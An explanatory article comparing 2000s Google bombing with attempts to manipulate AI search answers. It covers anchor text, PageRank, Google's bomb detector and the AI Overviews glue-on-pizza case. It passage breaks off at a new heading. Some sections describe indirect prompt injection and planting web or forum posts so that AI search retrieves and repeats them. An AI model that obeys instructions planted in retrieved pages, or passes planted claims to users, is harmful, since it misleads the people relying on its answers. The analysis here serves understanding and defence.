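# Google bombing as a precedent for manipulated web pages in AI search answers

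## Ranked search results and AI answers built from web pages

Google bombing was a practice of the 2000s in which many people linked to one web page with the same words so that Google would return that page in searches for those words, even if the page did not contain them. In the best-known case, a search for "miserable failure" returned George W. Bush's official White House biography as the first result. Many people now use AI search services, which fetch web pages and write answers from them, and some companies and pranksters try to influence those answers through what they publish. How useful Google bombing is as a precedent for these attempts depends on how search engines and AI search services each use web pages to produce what the user sees.

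In *Googlebombing 'failure'*, a post on Google's company blog, Mayer (2005) explained that the Bush result appeared because a number of webmasters had used the phrase to describe and link to the president's page. Some users had complained that the result showed political bias. But the insult came entirely from pairing the phrase with the page, since Google had written nothing about Bush and the pranksters had not changed his biography.

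In May 2024 Google opened its AI Overviews, AI-written summaries that appear with the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. That month someone searched for "cheese not sticking to pizza". According to Futurism's *In Deep Dish*, the overview suggested mixing some cheese into the sauce and adding about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue "to give it more tackiness". 404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the advice to an 11-year-old comment on the discussion site Reddit. The Daily Dot's *Google’s news AI search pulls answers from decade-old Reddit troll post* quoted the original, in which the commenter said glue would add "a little unique flavor".

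The connection is inferred from the resemblance between the two texts, but it is hard to doubt. Google's own *AI Overviews* conceded that some overviews had featured "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums" and gave the glue as an example. So the model had reproduced a bad source rather than invented the advice. The source was user-generated content (UGC), meaning a page that ordinary account holders can write or edit. A list of search results would have linked to the Reddit thread, where a reader could see the username and the remark about flavour. The overview left out those clues and put the glue among ordinary kitchen tips, under Google's name.

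### From a web page to a ranked list

Google's guide for site owners divides an ordinary search into three stages. The first is crawling, in which a program called Googlebot follows links from known pages to new ones and downloads their contents. Site owners can also submit lists of their pages. The second stage is indexing, in which Google's software analyses the text, titles and images, groups pages with similar content, picks one representative from each group and stores the information in a large database called the index. Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl or index a page, and many pages drop out at one of these two stages.

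The last stage, serving, begins when someone types a query. The search engine finds matching pages in its index, scores them and lists them by score. Google uses hundreds of factors to score pages, including the searcher's location, language and device.

Google bombs manipulated the score used to rank pages. Mayer said that a page's ranking at the time depended in large part on the number and relative popularity of the sites that linked to it. In this link vote, each link counted as evidence for the linked page, weighted by the standing of the linking page. Google also used a link's anchor text, its visible, clickable words, as a clue to what the linked page was about. A Google bomb, strictly defined, is a coordinated set of links with similar anchor text that makes a page rank for a phrase unrelated to it. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) notes that organisers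 had to persuade many websites to use particular words in a link to one target.

At the end of all this the searcher gets a list, and has to choose a link, open it and judge the page.

### From a web page to a written answer

AI search means a consumer service that shows a written answer with sources, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) on the open web. In RAG, a system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes its answer from them. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, describe a sequence that most such services share, although the companies disclose little about the details:

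1. Software rewrites the question into search queries. Google's current guide to its AI features gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model may issue several queries at once, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Google's name for this is query fan-out, and it means that a page can enter the process through a query the user never typed.
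2. A retriever, the component that selects candidate pages or passages, runs those queries. It may match words, or it may compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing texts, arranged so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. Google's AI features draw on its ordinary search index, so a page that Google has not indexed cannot appear in them.
3. A reranker reorders the candidates, scoring them for relevance and credibility.
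4. The language model reads the selected text. Reading here means only that the text becomes part of the model's input, along with the question, and affects the words the model produces.
5. The model writes the answer, and the service attaches citations.

The fourth step has no counterpart in a ranked list. It lets a page affect the wording of the answer, and it also makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text in a retrieved page as an instruction. A page that contained only the glue joke would not be an injection, because it would supply bad material but no instructions.

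Most of the pages an AI search consults are not cited in its answer. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3. Across 4,946 lists of sources, it cited 43.8% of the pages it had ranked first, 12.2% of those in places six to ten, and 3.5% of those in places eleven to twenty. An AI search therefore still ranks pages, and their position still matters a great deal, but the user no longer sees the list.

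Source preference is the tendency of an AI search service to cite the same few websites repeatedly. A manipulator can use this tendency when one of those websites lets anyone open an account and post.

### Two hurdles

A manipulator's page has to clear two hurdles: the system must retrieve it, and the model must then use it. For a single page and a single question,

P(mention) = P(retrieved) × P(mention given retrieved)

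An answer contains a mention if the manipulator's claim, product or marker phrase appears in its text. A page is "retrieved" if its text reaches the model after any reranking. Both factors are probabilities because asking the same question twice can bring back different pages and a different answer.

Suppose a kettle maker publishes a page about an invented kettle, the Tarn 2, and someone asks an AI search service 200 times which kettle is fastest. The service's language model receives the page in 50 of the 200 runs, so P(retrieved) is 0.25. In 20 of those 50 runs the answer recommends the Tarn 2, so P(mention given retrieved) is 0.4. The product of the two probabilities is 0.10, or 20 answers in 200.

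Doubling either factor would double the result, but one requires getting a page in front of the model and the other requires writing something the model will repeat. Laboratory tests can overstate the result because an experimenter who hands the page straight to the model sets P(retrieved) to 1. Such a test of the Tarn 2 page would yield 40%, four times the rate on the live service.

For a Google bomb, the second factor was close to 1, because the prank worked as soon as the search engine displayed the Bush biography at the top of its results.

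The two-factor formula is exact only if nothing except the page can put the claim into the answer. Otherwise a second term comes in:

P(mention) = P(retrieved) × P(mention given retrieved) + P(not retrieved) × P(mention given not retrieved)

If the Tarn 2 also appeared in 8% of the answers written without the maker's page, because the model knew the kettle from its training or had retrieved somebody else's review, that would add 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06 and bring the total to 0.16. The maker would be wrong to credit the page with all of it. The extra term can be large for established names. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes that answers can frequently mention brands familiar to the model while rarely citing the brands' own websites. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing posts about an invented concept that had not appeared on the web before, and by planting distinctive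 names, phrases and figures in the posts as markers. When a marker appeared in an answer, there was little doubt that it had come from their posts.

A citation, unlike a mention, lists a page as a source in an answer, whether or not the answer uses the page's claims. Either can occur without the other. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) scored almost 20,000 citations by how much they influenced the answers they appeared in. About a quarter served only as background. Pages that supplied a definition or a comparison had an average influence of about 0.15, compared with 0.05 for pages that the answer only pointed to as references. A manipulator's citation count may therefore include many citations that had no effect on the answer.

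Even the number of citations varies between studies. *What Drives AI Citations?* reports three per question for ChatGPT, while Liu and colleagues collected 12.6 per question from the same service. The two teams asked different questions and may well have had different rules for which on-screen links to count. Percentages of "pages cited" from separate studies can't be safely compared without checking what each study collected.

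### The comparison with Google bombing

Roytburg (2024) drew the comparison in a Fortune article, *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, published in June, about three weeks after the glue answer spread. By then The Verge had reported that Google repeated the advice when asked how much glue to add to pizza, this time citing a Business Insider article about the fiasco. 9to5Google also reported that overviews were using coverage of the episode to repeat the advice. Roytburg described Google itself as the only troll involved and concluded that the more journalists wrote about the error, the more they fed it, in "a kind of self-fulfilling feedback loop".

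This is a narrower claim than the headline suggests. The journalists were mocking the advice, not promoting it, so nobody set out to create the feedback loop. The evidence is also thin. Asking how much glue to add already assumes that glue should be added, and when Fortune's reporters tried various searches for pizza, cheese and glue, no overview appeared. The Verge's result shows that an article about an error can become the source for the same error, but nobody measured whether each further article made the error more likely.

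When Google (2007) announced a ranking change that weakened many Google bombs, it explained that searches would now typically return commentary and articles about the bombs. Such articles were harmless in a ranked list, but an AI Overview used an article about the glue answer as a source for another glue answer.

Later writers have mostly compared the problem to related cases. The Guardian (2024) quoted the security researcher Karsten Nohl, who likened the troubles of ChatGPT's search tool to "SEO poisoning", in which hackers push malicious sites up the search rankings. Nohl blamed OpenAI's inexperience in search and explicitly ruled out the language model as the cause. His explanation would make this an old search problem that OpenAI was new to, but Google already had long experience in search when it served the glue answer. In 2026, 404 Media described research on planted Reddit comments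 as, in effect, the pizza episode turned into a service.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the commercial practice of writing or placing web content so that AI answers cite or repeat it. It ranges from ordinary marketing to fabrication. A Google spokesperson quoted in The Tyee's *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026) said, "Attempts at gaming systems for financial gain are not new".

To call manipulated AI answers the new Google bombing is to make several claims at once, and some could hold while others fail:

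- Google bombing took coordination. Snopes traces the Bush bomb to a blogger who urged other people to add links. The glue answer apparently took one comment, by somebody with no plan at all. If coordination still matters, many pages from many publishers should do better than one well-placed page.
- Repetition counted, because links with the same words added up in the ranking. The same claim on several retrieved pages might add up in a model's answer, or the copies might count for little more than one. Roytburg's feedback loop needs the former.
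- The label came from third parties. "Miserable failure" appeared nowhere in the biography. For this to carry over, an AI search would have to fetch a page for words that only other pages apply to it, or else repeat what those other pages contain about it.
- The queries had little competition. Google's 2007 post gave the lack of relevant results for a phrase as part of the reason a bomb could work, and ClickZ's *Google's (and Inktomi's) Miserable Failure* pointed out that "miserable failure" had fewer than 200,000 matches. The modern equivalent is a low-competition query, a question on which the web holds little established material. Google blamed such a "data void" when an overview recommended eating rocks: almost nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages on the subject was satire that a geological software company had republished. The pizza case fits less well, since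 cheese slides off pizza in a great many kitchens.
- The target could be irrelevant. A ranked list displayed the Bush biography for "miserable failure" even though the page had nothing to do with the phrase. A language model that receives the same biography for the same query might ignore it, or summarise it accurately, or write that Bush was a miserable failure. Only the last of these would put the bombers' insult into the answer.

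## How repeated anchor text pushed a page to the top

The Bush biography could rank for a phrase it did not contain because Google indexed a link's text under the page the link led to, as well as the page the link was on. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described this design when Google was still a Stanford University prototype with 24 million pages. Most search engines at the time associated a link's text only with the page the link was on.

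In their 1998 paper on Google, founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page gave two main reasons for associating a link's anchor text with the page it points to. Anchor text often describes a page more accurately than the page's own text does. Links can also point to items with little or no text for a search engine to read, such as images, programs and databases. In the paper's sample search for "bill clinton", the first result had no title because Google had never downloaded the page and had judged it a good answer from anchor text alone. The fifth result was an email address, also found through anchor text.

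Ranking pages by their own words alone worked poorly and was easy to abuse. Brin and Page had seen a search for "Bill Clinton" on a major search engine return a page with only a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". They complained that site owners abused any text that visitors could not see, and that companies specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Other people's links were harder for a site owner to fake. Brin and Page thought a personalised version of their link-based ranking could make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system".

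"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine" identified one danger in relying on links: Google could return a page that had never existed if links pointed to it. Google bombers exploited a different weakness by linking to real pages with anchor text that misdescribed them.

### Early experiments with anchor text

Craswell, Hawking and Robertson (2001), in *Effective Site Finding Using Link Anchor Information*, tested anchor text on the narrow task of finding a particular website's main page. They ranked pages once by their own words and once by the anchor text of the links to them. Both rankings used BM25, a standard formula for scoring how well a text matches a query. They found that anchor text was twice as effective as the pages' own words, across 200 queries on 18.5 million documents and 100 queries on 400,000.

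Anchor text helped much more with finding homepages than with finding pages about a topic. *The Very Large Collection and Web Tracks* (Hawking and Craswell, 2004) reviews seven years of experiments at the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups run their systems on the same documents and queries. In 1999 the task was to find as many pages as possible about a topic, and 20 of the 44 entries in one contest used evidence from links. Most of them did about as well as the same system without links, or slightly worse. Anchor text helped greatly when the task changed to finding homepages. Hawking and Craswell point out that a homepage may contain no text that matches the query, or no text at all.

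This difference helps explain Google bombs. Anchor text works well for homepages because many people independently use the same words, usually a name, to link to the same page. A few hundred bloggers who agree to link "miserable failure" to the Bush biography produce the same pattern, as if the phrase were the page's name.

In *Analysis of Anchor Text for Web Search*, Eiron and McCurley (2003) studied why anchor text helps search, using almost three million documents and five months of searches from IBM's internal network. They argued that anchor text resembles a query because both are usually a few words long and summarise what somebody wants or expects to find. An employee might search for "layoffs", for instance, when the company's own pages use a gentler word. Anchor text alone returned at least one result for 60% of a sample of queries, compared with 55% for page titles and 79% for the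 pages' full text.

Of 1,000 pages picked at random, 130 contained none of the words in the links that pointed to them. Much of the unmatched link text was harmless navigation, such as "next" and "click here". In actual searches, 86.5% of the pages that Eiron and McCurley found through anchor text also turned up in a search of the full text. A Google bomb's target was like the other 13.5%, which turned up only through anchor text. The two researchers had chosen IBM's network for the test partly to avoid the problem of authors competing for attention.

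Anchor text also helped with topic searches in a later test on a larger collection. In *The Importance of Anchor Text for Ad Hoc Search Revisited* (2010), Koolen and Kamps searched 50 million English pages. They estimated that 56% of the first 30 results were relevant when they used anchor text alone, compared with 31% when they used full text. Anchor text did worse over the whole list of results because it missed many relevant pages with few or no links. A blend of 70% full-text score and 30% anchor-text score beat full text alone on both measures.

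### PageRank and a teaching model

PageRank, Google's measure of a page's importance, put the link vote into mathematical form. Brin and Page defined the PageRank of a page A as

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, and C(T) is the number of links on page T. The constant d, which Brin and Page usually set to 0.85, limits how much PageRank passes through links. Because each page's PageRank depends on the PageRanks of the pages linking to it, a computer starts with a guess for every page and repeats the calculation until the results barely change.

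With the formula in this form, the average PageRank is 1 if every page links to something. (Brin and Page wrote that all the PageRanks add up to one, but that would require dividing 1 − d by the number of pages.) A blog page with a PageRank of 1 and ten links passes 0.1 through each link, before the reduction by d. Putting 300 links on one page only divides that page's PageRank into 300 parts, so bombers needed links from many pages.

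The prototype combined PageRank with a weighted count of matching words, giving matches in titles, anchor text, web addresses and ordinary text their own weights. It searched a small index of titles and anchor text before searching the full text of pages, so a page could become a candidate because of its anchor text alone.

The model below is a teaching model, far simpler than Google's formula:

score = body match + sum over incoming links of (weight of linking page × anchor match)

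Body match measures how well the page's own text fits the search phrase, on a scale from 0 to 10. Anchor match is 1 if a link uses the phrase and 0 otherwise. The weight of a linking page is its PageRank divided by the number of links on it, so the average blog page, with a PageRank of 1 and ten links, has a weight of 0.1.

Suppose 300 bloggers want an unpopular mayor's official page to rank first in searches for "damp firework". The page never mentions fireworks, so its body match is 0. Each blogger adds one link to the page with those two words as the anchor text. The table compares the mayor's page with its rivals for that phrase, and then for "fireworks", as if the bloggers had chosen that word instead.

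| Search phrase | Page | Body match | Links using the phrase | Weight of each linking page | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| damp firework | Mayor's official page | 0 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |
| damp firework | Advice on storing fireworks | 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 14 |
| damp firework | Forum thread about a damp firework | 9 | 0 | none | 9 |
| fireworks | National fireworks retailer | 10 | 4,000 | 0.5 | 2,010 |
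| fireworks | Mayor's official page | 0 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 |

The mayor's page easily ranks first for "damp firework", where 141 links would have been enough. The same effort falls far short for "fireworks", where the bloggers would need 20,101 links of the same weight to pass the retailer, or 403 links from prominent sites with a weight of 5.

The wording of the links matters as much as their number. If 100 of the bloggers write "damp firework", 100 write "damp squib" and 100 write "failed rocket", the mayor's page scores only 10 for each phrase. It then ranks below the storage advice for "damp firework", even though all 300 bloggers are making the same complaint.

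The model leaves out two things that mattered in the 1998 design. First, repeated matches in that design soon stopped adding much, so 300 identical links would have counted for less than 300 times one link. Researchers were still studying how quickly the benefit should level off. *Toward Better Weighting of Anchors* (Hawking, Upstill and Craswell, 2004) suggested that searches for particular sites might improve if repeated anchor words kept more of their value. That change would also have given more influence to people who copied the same link in bulk.

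The model also leaves out the target page's own PageRank. The Bush biography was on a prominent government site with plenty of ordinary links. These probably helped the prank because they already made the page look important, so the bombers only had to make it look relevant to "miserable failure".

### From "talentless hack" to "waffles"

In 1999, before the term "Google bombing" existed, a search for "more evil than Satan" returned Microsoft's home page, according to *Deconstructing Google bombs* (Tatum, 2005). Adam Mathes, a columnist for an online magazine, coined the term on 6 April 2001 and tried the technique on his friend Andy Pressman.

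Mathes asked readers to link to Pressman's website with the words "talentless hack". Many of them kept blogs and could add a link in a minute. In instructions that survive in a blog post, *Google Bombs* (2003), he told anyone without a website to get one from a free host. Everyone was to include the same ready-made link each time they updated their site, about three to five times a week. In a Fibreculture Journal essay, Byrne (2004) reports that Pressman's site ranked first within days and stayed there for at least eleven months.

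By 2004, however, the top result for "talentless hack" was Mathes's article, and Pressman's site no longer appeared in the first ten pages of results. Byrne attributes the drop to blog links losing value as they move from the front page, which has many incoming links, to an archive page with few. Meanwhile, publicity about the prank had associated the phrase with the article that proposed it.

Dick Gephardt, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, used the phrase "miserable failure" against Bush in September 2003. At the end of October, the blogger George Johnston published the code for linking the phrase to Bush's biography and urged readers to copy it. Snopes' *Miserable Failure* (2003) follows Johnston's progress reports, in which the biography ranked second by the last week of November and first soon afterwards.

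Nobody outside Google could count the links that used the phrase. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search engines, estimated in ClickZ in January 2004 that there were "at most a few hundred", and possibly fewer. He also found the biography on top at Inktomi, a rival search engine, but not at Teoma, which analysed links differently. Teoma seems to have lost this advantage by September 2005, when the biography ranked first for the phrase at Google, Yahoo and Ask Jeeves, which owned Teoma, and ninth at MSN, according to Search Engine Watch's *Googlebombing Now A "Prank" And Not Web's Opinion, Says Google*. Sullivan preferred the term "link bombing" because the tactic also worked on search engines other than Google.

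Bush's supporters retaliated by linking "miserable failure" to the websites of the film-maker Michael Moore, former president Jimmy Carter and Hillary Clinton. A link could only add to the score of the page it pointed to, so they could only push Bush's biography down by lifting another page above it. Moore's site apparently reached second place, but the evidence is slight. It comes from a reader's recollection in a comment under *Algorithm to reduce Googlebomb impact*, a blog post by Cutts, the head of Google's web spam team.

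In April 2004 Ken Jacobson, a law student in Pittsburgh, started a campaign to link the word "waffles" to the website of John Kerry, who was running against Bush. Kerry's critics accused him of constantly changing his position. The campaign also worked. *What's a Google Bomb?*, a forum post from the period, noted that a search for "waffles" still led to Kerry's site even though the page did not contain the word.

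When pushing a page to the top for a phrase, the number of competing pages matters less than the strength of the best one. The web had plenty of waffle recipes, but that did not necessarily make "waffles" a harder target than "miserable failure". In the teaching model, a recipe page with no incoming "waffles" links can score no more than 10, and a thousand such pages are no harder to beat than one.

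### Did the results reflect opinion on the web?

Google at first defended the Bush result. Craig Silverstein, its director of technology, told The New York Times in December 2003 that the prank didn't hurt any users, because it hadn't pushed aside a clearly legitimate site for "miserable failure". He said Google's results "just reflect the opinion on the Web".

Sullivan rejected both claims. Gephardt's campaign site was an original source of the phrase and explained its connection with Bush far better than the biography did, yet it had fallen from third to seventh place in three weeks. An Atlantic Monthly article about Gephardt's use of the phrase had slipped from second to sixth. Sullivan also argued that a few hundred links could hardly represent the views of millions of users, and he called the result "a particular opinion on the Web".

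Byrne was more sympathetic to Google, arguing that the search engine measured what people did with links, that anyone could add more, and that a list of several results left room for competing ideas. But counting links is a poor way to poll opinion, even when anyone can take part. The ranking did not count people who disagreed but did nothing, and people who disagreed and linked to the biography as "President Bush" could only raise its PageRank. Google had changed its language by September 2005, when Mayer's post on the company blog called the bombers "determined pranksters" and did not repeat Google's earlier claim about opinion.

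### Who made the links

Tatum made the most detailed attempt to find out who took part. He searched Google for pages that linked to the Bush biography and found 2,690 links. Removing repeats from the same domain left about 1,000, which Tatum sorted by origin. Government sites accounted for 43%, and Tatum considered these links legitimate. Another 43% came from blogs and personal pages, most of which were taking part in a Google bomb. The rest came from a mixture of sources, including schools, news sites and activists.

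That makes roughly 430 blogs and personal sites, which is compatible with Sullivan's estimate from early 2004, although the two figures measure different things. Tatum counted sites about a year and a half later and found that people were targeting the same page with at least three other bombs: "failure", "unelectable" and "worst president ever".

Search Engine Watch's *Looking At Google Bombs, But Not Very Well* (2005) raised the more serious problem that Google's link search showed only some of the links Google had recorded, while MSN reported nearly 30,000 links to the same page. Tatum's percentages therefore describe an unknown selection of the links, and blogs may have made up much more or much less than 43% of the full set. The finding that hundreds of small sites took part still holds, because including the missing links could only raise that number.

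Tatum also described an experiment from the summer of 2005, in which undergraduates on one university course tried to make a library project about September 11 the first result for "issues that matter", and succeeded. Tatum concluded that a Google bomb still needed surprisingly few participants, particularly for an uncommon search term.

### The conditions for success

Google noted in 2007 that bombs very rarely happened for common queries, and Byrne's example of the name "Microsoft" shows why. So many sites already linked to Microsoft by name that a protest page would need either an enormous number of links or some from very highly ranked pages to appear beside the company's own.

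A 2004 campaign shows that a search term's rarity is only a rough guide to how easily links can change its results. A search for "Jew" returned an anti-Semitic website first, so the editor of a Jewish culture site asked people to link the word to Wikipedia's article about it. Within about a month the article ranked first, although the word had more than four million matches. The page it displaced was weak. Tatum found no sign that anything except links within its own site supported its ranking, and Google explained that Jewish organisations were more likely to use the word "Jewish". The campaign used the same technique as a Google bomb, but it was not one in the strict sense because the article was plainly relevant.

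Blogs made links very easy to create. Tatum found that 87% of the links to the Wikipedia article came from blogs. No single blog needed much influence if enough of them linked to the page.

Mathes and Johnston each supplied a finished link, so everyone who copied it used the same address and phrase. This was probably more useful than any argument they made, because a hundred links with a hundred different insults for Bush would have had little effect on any one search.

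Neither the White House nor Kerry's campaign had to change a page for a bomb to work, and neither could easily stop one, because the links were on other people's sites.

A successful Google bomb could last for years without further organisation. Bar-Ilan (2007), in *Google bombing from a time perspective*, checked nine bombs that had once worked and were between 10 and 40 months old in August 2005, before Google's 2007 change to its ranking. Six of the target pages still held top positions and three had lost theirs. Bar-Ilan also analysed a random 20% of the pages linking to the targets, and concluded that a bomb's survival depended on the community behind it and on whether its purpose was humour, ego or ideology. The sample contains only successes, and nobody seems to have counted the campaigns that attracted few links and disappeared, so the famous cases can't show how often Google bombs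 worked.

### Pranks and bought links

Businesses used links in much the same way to promote themselves. Bar-Ilan (2007), in *Manipulating search engine algorithms*, contrasts people who pay for search engine optimisation with those who rely on the power of the crowd. A company that bought links usually wanted its own site to rank for a phrase that customers typed, so it faced competitors doing the same. Google bombers usually promoted somebody else's site for a query that, as Cutts noted in *Detecting Googlebombs* (2009), its owner normally would not want.

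Sullivan observed in 2005 that Google apparently tolerated pranks but might classify manipulation for commercial gain as spam and ban the sites involved. He suspected that Google might have stepped in if someone had bought the few hundred links to the Bush biography.

Byrne defended the distinction by arguing that a Google bomb had to persuade many separate people, while a single company could set up a "link farm", a group of websites that exist to link to the pages it wants to promote. Byrne also wrote, without giving figures, that link farms had been highly ineffective. The argument works for crude link farms, whose sites have one owner and few links from anyone else, but not for a buyer who pays 300 independent bloggers to use the same two words. In the teaching model, their links add 30 to the mayor's score, the same as if the bloggers had done it for fun.

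## How Google detected and weakened Google bombs

In September 2005, the Bush biography also ranked first for the single word "failure", and Google left it there. Network Computing's *Google Won't Remove "Failure" Link To Bush* quoted Mayer as saying that the company did not condone Google bombing but was "reluctant to alter our results by hand". Sixteen months later, Google used software to change the results.

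Cutts and his colleagues Ryan Moulton and Kendra Carattini announced the change on 25 January 2007. They said a new analysis of the web's links had led searches to return discussion of the bombs instead of the bombed pages. Google said there were fewer than a hundred well-known bombs and did not claim to have dealt with all of them.

Google had given the pranks low priority because they affected phrases that few people searched for. It acted because more and more people thought the results were the company's own opinion or that its staff had added them by hand. An algorithm was also more practical than manual editing because it could find bombs in many languages. Cutts mentioned a Dutch one, "raar kapsel" (strange hairdo), that no longer worked.

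In replies to readers of his blog, Cutts wrote that the change did not alter the general weight of anchor text and applied only when people raised somebody else's site in the results. By that definition "french military victories" was not a Google bomb, because the owner of the top result wanted to be there. One reader asked how Google could know what an owner wanted. Google could not know this directly, so the software must have inferred it from something in the links or the pages.

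### A detector and a mitigation step

Google outlined the system two years later. According to Cutts, it had two algorithmic parts. A detector looked for Google bombs, and a mitigation step reduced the effect of those it found. The mitigation step ran all the time in Google's live search system. The detector had to process the entire web index, and Google ran it only five or six times in 2008.

Google gave its reasons in a post that survives in Florist SEO Watch's *Detecting New "Googlebombs"* (2009). The detector took a lot of computing power, and real Google bombs were rare. Google's staff joked that there were more articles about Google bombs than actual bombs.

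If the runs in 2008 were evenly spaced, they were nine or ten weeks apart, so a new bomb could work for weeks before the detector next ran. Something similar had happened in April 2007, three months after the fix, when the comedian Stephen Colbert's website ranked first for "greatest living American", although the phrase did not appear on the page. By May it had lost that ranking.

Sullivan asked Google whether somebody had removed the Colbert bomb by hand, and published the replies in Search Engine Land's *Google Says Stephen Colbert Is No Longer The Greatest Living American*. Adam Lasnik of Google said the company made no manual changes and preferred to avoid all false positives, even if that meant acting more slowly and missing some bombs. For example, it did not want to disturb results for breaking news, when many people may suddenly link to one page with the same words for good reason.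 Cutts added that Google had released fresh data from the detector, which didn't run every day.

Google has not published the mitigation formula. The simplest version would ignore links that used a flagged phrase to point to a flagged page. In the teaching model, the mayor's score for "damp firework" would fall from 30 to 0, and the advice on storing fireworks would move into first place with 14. Now suppose a newspaper article about the prank contains the phrase, giving it a body match of 9, and 20 sites with a weight of 0.5 each link to it using the same words. It scores 9 + 20 × 0.5 = 19 and ranks first. Ignoring the flagged links may have been enough to replace bombed pages with discussion of the bombs, because the publicity had already produced pages that matched the phrase.

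### How "failure" came back

Google's fix for "miserable failure" held, but in April 2007 the Bush biography ranked for "failure" again after the White House briefly used the word on the page. The page dropped in the rankings once the word was gone. Sullivan concluded in Search Engine Land's *Bush* that using a bombed word on the target page overrode Google's fix.

On 7 January 2009, Sullivan found the president's page back among the top results for "failure". The earlier explanation could not apply, because the word appeared neither on the live page nor in Google's stored copy.

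Cutts explained that the detector had not flagged "failure" when it ran in December 2008. He wrote that the links on the web and the way Google crawls them both change over time. Sullivan objected that Google already knew about this bomb. Apparently each run of the detector replaced the previous list of bombs, so Google could lose track of one it had caught before. A permanent list would have prevented the lapse, but it could also have kept suppressing a page after the phrase had become a fair description of it.

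Barack Obama then inherited the problem. In September 2006 Bush's staff had moved his biography to a general address for the current president and redirected the old address there. In January 2009 Obama's staff permanently redirected the old Bush biography to Obama's. A permanent redirect signals to search engines that a new page has replaced the old one, so the old links counted for Obama's page. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009) found that Obama's page ranked second for "miserable failure" at Yahoo, just behind Bush's.

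Obama's biography reached first place on Google for "failure" on the morning of 23 January. By 3:50 that afternoon it had disappeared from the results. Sullivan noted in Search Engine Land's *Obama Is “Failure” At Google & “Miserable Failure” At Yahoo* that the White House had changed nothing in the meantime, but his article had appeared a few hours before the page disappeared. He predicted more questions about how automated the fix was.

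Cutts confirmed that Google had rerun the detector because of the publicity, but insisted that the company would have left the result alone if the detector had missed it. Nobody outside Google could check his account, but if it is accurate, the word "algorithmic" is fair, because people chose when to run the detector but not which results it changed.

The same run caught "cheerful achievement", a phrase that admirers had just used to push Obama's biography to the top of the results. Eric Baillargeon, a French speaker who took part, called it an "anti-bomb" in honour of the new president. Another reader of Cutts's blog thought it barely counted as a bomb, since the phrase had been almost absent from the web before 22 January and was easy to rank for. The detector caught it within days, and Google removed the flattering result along with an insulting one. Some readers still accused Google of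 protecting Obama within days after leaving Bush exposed for years, but Google had no detector for most of those years.

Small changes in wording could get around the fix. In November 2009 Obama's page ranked first for "who is failure" but was not in the first 50 results for "failure", "miserable failure" or "who is a failure". In Search Engine Land's *Obama*, Sullivan suspected that a leftover redirect was still passing some of the links to Bush's page on to Obama's. Google seems to have weakened the links only for particular phrases.

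The fix did not cover every part of the results page either. Search Engine Land reported that when Google introduced the Knowledge Graph, a database that supplies panels of facts beside the results, a search for "miserable failure" brought up the panel about Bush. Google had removed his biography from the top of the results five years earlier.

### What the detector may have looked for

Google has never published the detector's signals. It confirmed that the 2007 change came from better analysis of links, but outsiders had to infer the rest from patents and search results.

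A reader of Cutts's blog suggested that Google might look more closely at a page when a high percentage of the links to it used exactly the same words. That test can't be enough by itself, because most people link to a company with its name. Google could narrow the search by checking whether the words in the links were missing from the page, and the return of "failure" in April 2007 suggests that the page's own words did matter. But ordinary links can also use words that the page doesn't contain. The download page for Adobe Reader ranked first for "click here" without containing those words, and it still did after the fix.

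Yahoo applied for a patent in December 2007 that shows how an engine might separate the two cases. Its method looks at where all the links with a given phrase lead, and measures their concentration as entropy, which is low when nearly all of them lead to one page. In the teaching model, 312 links use "damp firework", and 300 of them point to the mayor. The entropy is

−(300/312) × log₂(300/312) − (12/312) × log₂(12/312) ≈ 0.24 bits

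If the links were split evenly between the two pages, the entropy would be 1 bit. "Click here" links lead to millions of different pages, so their entropy would be very high and this test would not flag Adobe's page as the target of a Google bomb.

Yahoo's method also compares sentiment. It treats a link as suspect if its phrase is insulting, the page it links to is not, and most other links to that page are acceptable. There is no sign that Yahoo used this method or that it worked in practice. Almost two years after the application, the Bush biography still ranked fifth on Yahoo for "miserable failure". Google's detector probably did not depend on insults, since it caught "cheerful achievement".

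The most discussed candidate for the fix is a Google patent application by Anna Patterson on phrase-based indexing. The application describes how people can "bomb" a search engine with anchor text and offers a way to prevent it. Bill Slawski, who studied search patents, pointed to it the day the fix became public. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Bombs Defused* (2007) reported that Cutts praised the find but would neither confirm nor deny that Google used the method.

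Phrase-based indexing first learns which phrases belong together. It counts two phrases as related if they occur on the same pages more than 100 times as often as chance would predict. For each link, the system then records which phrases related to the anchor text appear on the linking page and which appear on the target. It turns each record into a number, giving the most closely related phrases the most weight, and calculates

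anchor score = sum over incoming links of (linking page's number × target page's number)

Phrases related to "damp firework" might include "fuse" and "sparkler". If the mayor's page contains none of them, its number and its anchor score are both 0, even with 300,000 links.

The method is less strict than a check for the anchor text itself. In the patent's example, a page that never uses the phrase "Australian Shepherd" still gets credit for links with those words because it mentions "blue merle", "red merle" and "tricolor", which are coat colours of the breed. A homepage that omits the obvious search term could therefore still benefit from its links.

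However, the patent fits poorly with what Google later disclosed. Phrase-based indexing applies its test to every link as the engine builds its index, so it would have changed the weight of anchor text across the web. Cutts described a separate detector that ran a few times a year and affected only Google bombs. The 2007 fix was probably not the system in the patent, though Google may have borrowed the idea of related phrases for it.

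### Bought and automated links

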